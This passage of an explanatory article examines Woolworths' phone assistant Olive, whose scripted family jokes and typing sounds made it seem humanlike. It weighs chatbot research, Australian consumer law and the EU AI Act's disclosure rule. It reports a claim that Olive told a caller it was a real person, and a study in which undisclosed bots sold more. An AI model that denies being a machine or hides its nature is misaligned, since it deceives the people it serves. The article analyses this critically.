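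It is much more serious for Olive to deny being a machine. If a caller sincerely asks whether Olive is a person and it answers yes, it has given a false answer to a factual question. The X user who reported such a claim didn't say whether their mother had asked.

In a real call, callers hear the natural voice, the sound of typing and a remark about an uncle together. Each suggests that the speaker is a person, and a caller who would not be fooled by any one of them alone might be fooled by the combination.

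### Why give a supermarket bot a personality

Woolworths had ordinary commercial reasons for making Olive friendly. Gal writes in the University of Sydney article that people tend to respond well to warm, conversational interfaces, and that chatbots with a name and personality generally produce more engagement, satisfaction and trust. A customer who feels at ease is more likely to complete a transaction and come back. A company can get these benefits without deceiving anyone. The PwC guide recommends giving an assistant likeable traits but also warns that designers often confuse having a personality with being a person.

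Woolworths' report of "very positive" feedback fits this research, though customers who compliment a bot are probably not typical. Australians in general are much less impressed with AI in services. *9 in 10 Australians think AI is not improving products and services* (Kollmorgen, 2026) reports a CHOICE survey in October in which fewer than one in ten respondents said that AI was making things better. The title overstates that result if some respondents were undecided. The article lists "totally unhelpful chatbots" among the things people are tired of, but a chatbot can be unhelpful without a humanlike personality. The survey is better evidence of how people feel about AI when they ring Olive than of what they think of its personality.

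*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) found that customers respond differently to a humanlike chatbot when they are angry. In one experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they had bought a camera for a trip and that it had arrived broken. Half of them read a more infuriating version, in which the delivery was late and staff kept them on hold and passed them around. All the participants then typed their complaint to either "the Automated Customer Service Center" or "Jamie, the Customer Service Assistant", which had a face and called itself "I". Both bots followed the same steps and ended by promising that a member of staff would get in touch.

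Angry participants gave the plain bot 2.58 stars out of five on average and Jamie 2.09. Calm participants rated Jamie slightly higher, 3.44 to 3.16, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In another version of the study, with a sad story instead of an infuriating one, people preferred Jamie, so a bad mood in general doesn't explain why angry participants rated Jamie lower.

The researchers argue that a humanlike bot raises hopes it can't meet, and that angry people punish the company for the disappointment. In another experiment, 192 people expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 on a seven-point scale). Afterwards they rated the two about equally. Angry participants who had dealt with Jamie were also less willing to buy from the company. The evidence that raised hopes caused this is weaker, because the researchers found no clear difference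 between the effect of those hopes on angry customers and on calm ones.

Customers can react badly to a humanlike bot without being fooled by it. In a third experiment by Crolic and colleagues, most participants were fairly sure they had been talking to a bot. They still thought less of the company when the bot, Jamie, failed to settle the problem, though not when it succeeded. LyndonM's irritation with Olive looks similar.

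### From typed chats to phone calls

All of these experiments used typed chat, so some of the results may not carry over to a phone call. None tested a bot that talked about its relatives. The version of Jamie closest to Olive had a name and said "I" but had no face. After an unresolved problem, people rated the company at 4.69 out of seven with this version, compared with 5.06 for the plain bot and 4.28 for the full Jamie, but the result did not differ reliably from either. That suggests a weaker effect for a bot nobody can see. But a voice may be a stronger human cue than a cartoon face, and a caller can't skim past a joke, so the effect could also be larger on the phone.

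The researchers also analysed real text chats from 2016 and 2017 between a mobile phone company's customers and a bot with a name, a face and a page about its likes and dislikes. Among angry customers, those who addressed the bot by name tended to be less satisfied. But people sometimes use a name because they are losing patience, so it is unclear whether the dissatisfaction or the use of the name came first.

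These chatbots are primitive by today's standards, but that matters less here because the old Olive was primitive too. Jamie took customers through fixed questions and menus, much as Olive took callers through an identity check. The results are a poorer guide to the Olive that Woolworths released in July, because a bot that solves more problems should disappoint fewer people.

*Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019) reports an older experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a real sales call from either a bot or a human. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, an announcement by the study's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When bots said at the start that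 they were bots, purchases were more than 79.7 percent lower than with undisclosed bots.

A fall of that size would be hard to explain if the other customers had already worked out that they were talking to a machine. Many evidently couldn't tell, even with the voices available in 2019, which weakens the argument that callers always recognise a bot. But those customers were answering an unexpected sales call, whereas people who ring a supermarket's service line in 2026 more or less expect a bot to answer.

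Luo and colleagues also show why a company might prefer not to tell customers that they are talking to a machine. Woolworths had less to gain from staying silent, because people rang Olive about deliveries and refunds, not to buy something. Silence could still have helped the company, whether or not anyone there thought of it. Woolworths wanted Olive to finish more conversations without staff, and a caller who believes that a person has already answered has no reason to ask for one.

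### Misleading conduct under Australian law

The main Australian rule, section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law, prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to mislead or deceive. A business can break the rule without meaning to, so it would not help Woolworths that an employee wrote the lines to be friendly. Nobody has to prove that a particular caller was fooled.

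Most of the elements are easy to establish. Woolworths is a company, and a call about groceries that a customer has paid for is part of its trade. The birthday lines were the company's conduct even though a machine read them out, because its employee wrote them and its phone system played them. In Moffatt v Air Canada, the tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, and that argument would be even weaker for a scripted response.

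The difficult question is whether the lines were misleading. When a business addresses the public, Australian courts consider how an ordinary or reasonable member of the audience would understand its words. The High Court explained this in 2000 in Campomar v Nike, a case about a perfume sold under the sportswear company's name. Courts look at the conduct as a whole and may disregard extreme or fanciful reactions. The conduct must have a real chance of leading people into error, and making them wonder is not enough.

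A lawyer acting against Woolworths would start by pointing out that almost anybody might ring a supermarket, including people who are old, distracted or not fluent in English. A reasonable person in a hurry doesn't analyse every word. Such a caller hears a voice, then typing, then a remark about a mother. The website's warning that Olive was powered by AI doesn't help somebody on the phone. The lawyer could also argue that even a few minutes of mistaken belief matters, because it may affect what the caller tells Olive or whether the caller asks for a member of staff.

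Woolworths would answer that people have been talking to automated phone menus for decades. A voice that asks for a date of birth and postcode in a fixed order sounds like one of those menus, and a reasonable caller who then hears that its uncle was a fuel cell will take this as a joke. Both Reddit users recognised that they were talking to a machine. The mother in the X post may have been puzzled by a strange remark, but that does not mean she was misled.

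Woolworths has the stronger argument on the birthday lines alone. Its argument would be much weaker if the line about Olive's mother didn't include a joke about being a machine, or if callers could easily miss the joke. How Olive introduced itself also matters, but none of the callers' accounts includes the wording of its greeting. A claim based on the family stories would probably fail if each call began with "I'm Olive, Woolworths' automated assistant", but the outcome would be less certain if Olive gave only its name.

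An actual claim to be a real person would be plainly false, and if Olive made it in reply to a sincere question, Woolworths would find it very hard to defend as banter. A recording of the call described on X could therefore settle the legal question as well as whether Olive made the claim.

Even a successful case might not achieve much. A customer seeking damages has to show that the misleading conduct caused a loss, and a court would award very little for half a minute of irritation. Section 18 carries no fines, although other sections that prohibit particular kinds of false claim do. The ACCC could ask a court to order Woolworths to stop using the lines, but the company has already deleted them.

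Neither Gal nor The Robin Report mentions any regulator looking into the birthday lines. That doesn't rule out an investigation, because the ACCC often makes inquiries without announcing them.

### Unfair practices and the duty to disclose

Some conduct is unfair without being misleading, and the Australian government has promised to deal with it. CHOICE (2026) reported in its February magazine that the government had vowed the previous October to ban unfair business practices. The headline mentioned subscription traps and drip pricing, which means adding fees one at a time as a customer gets closer to paying. The government had not yet enacted the ban when callers heard Olive's birthday lines.

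In its 2024 consultation on the reform, the Treasury proposed prohibiting conduct that unreasonably manipulates a consumer's economic decisions and is likely to cause real detriment. A joke about an uncle is very unlikely to meet that test, but a bot that told sad stories about its family to stop someone from cancelling a subscription might well meet it.

A ban on unfair practices would not necessarily require a bot to identify itself. In February 2026 Australia had no general law requiring businesses to tell callers they were talking to a machine, though there is public support for something close to it. In 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) surveyed 1,504 adults about AI that makes decisions affecting them, and 79 percent said it was essential to be told when an organisation uses it, up from 71 percent in 2023. Moving a delivery is a smaller decision than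 approving a loan, but it would be odd to want to know about AI in a loan application and not on the phone.

Only 37 percent found it acceptable for customer service chatbots to use personal information. Discomfort was also more common among people aged 50 and over (49 percent) than among younger adults (27 percent), though this doesn't mean older people are worse at recognising a bot. Olive's jokes about dates of birth therefore reached many people who were already uneasy about giving theirs to a machine.

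The European Union's AI Act goes further. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people are told clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. The Act, as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the rule's start date, so it would not have bound even a European supermarket in February. The Act also doesn't cover Woolworths' calls with customers in Australia.

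A similar rule in Australia would probably have covered the old Olive, even though a person had written its jokes. The Act's definition of AI depends on whether a system infers how to produce its output, and Olive used machine learning to work out what callers wanted. The definition would not cover a purely rule-based keypad menu.

Article 50 makes an exception where the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, taking the circumstances into account. Woolworths could have argued that everybody knows a bot answers the phone at a big supermarket. But humanlike features such as Olive's typing sounds and talk of relatives would have weakened that argument by making it less obvious that callers were speaking to a machine.

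Complying with Article 50 would take one sentence at the start of the call, telling callers that they are speaking to an AI. The article doesn't prohibit a bot from having a personality or even an invented family, so Olive could still have told callers about its mother, and more of them would probably have understood that the mother was a joke.
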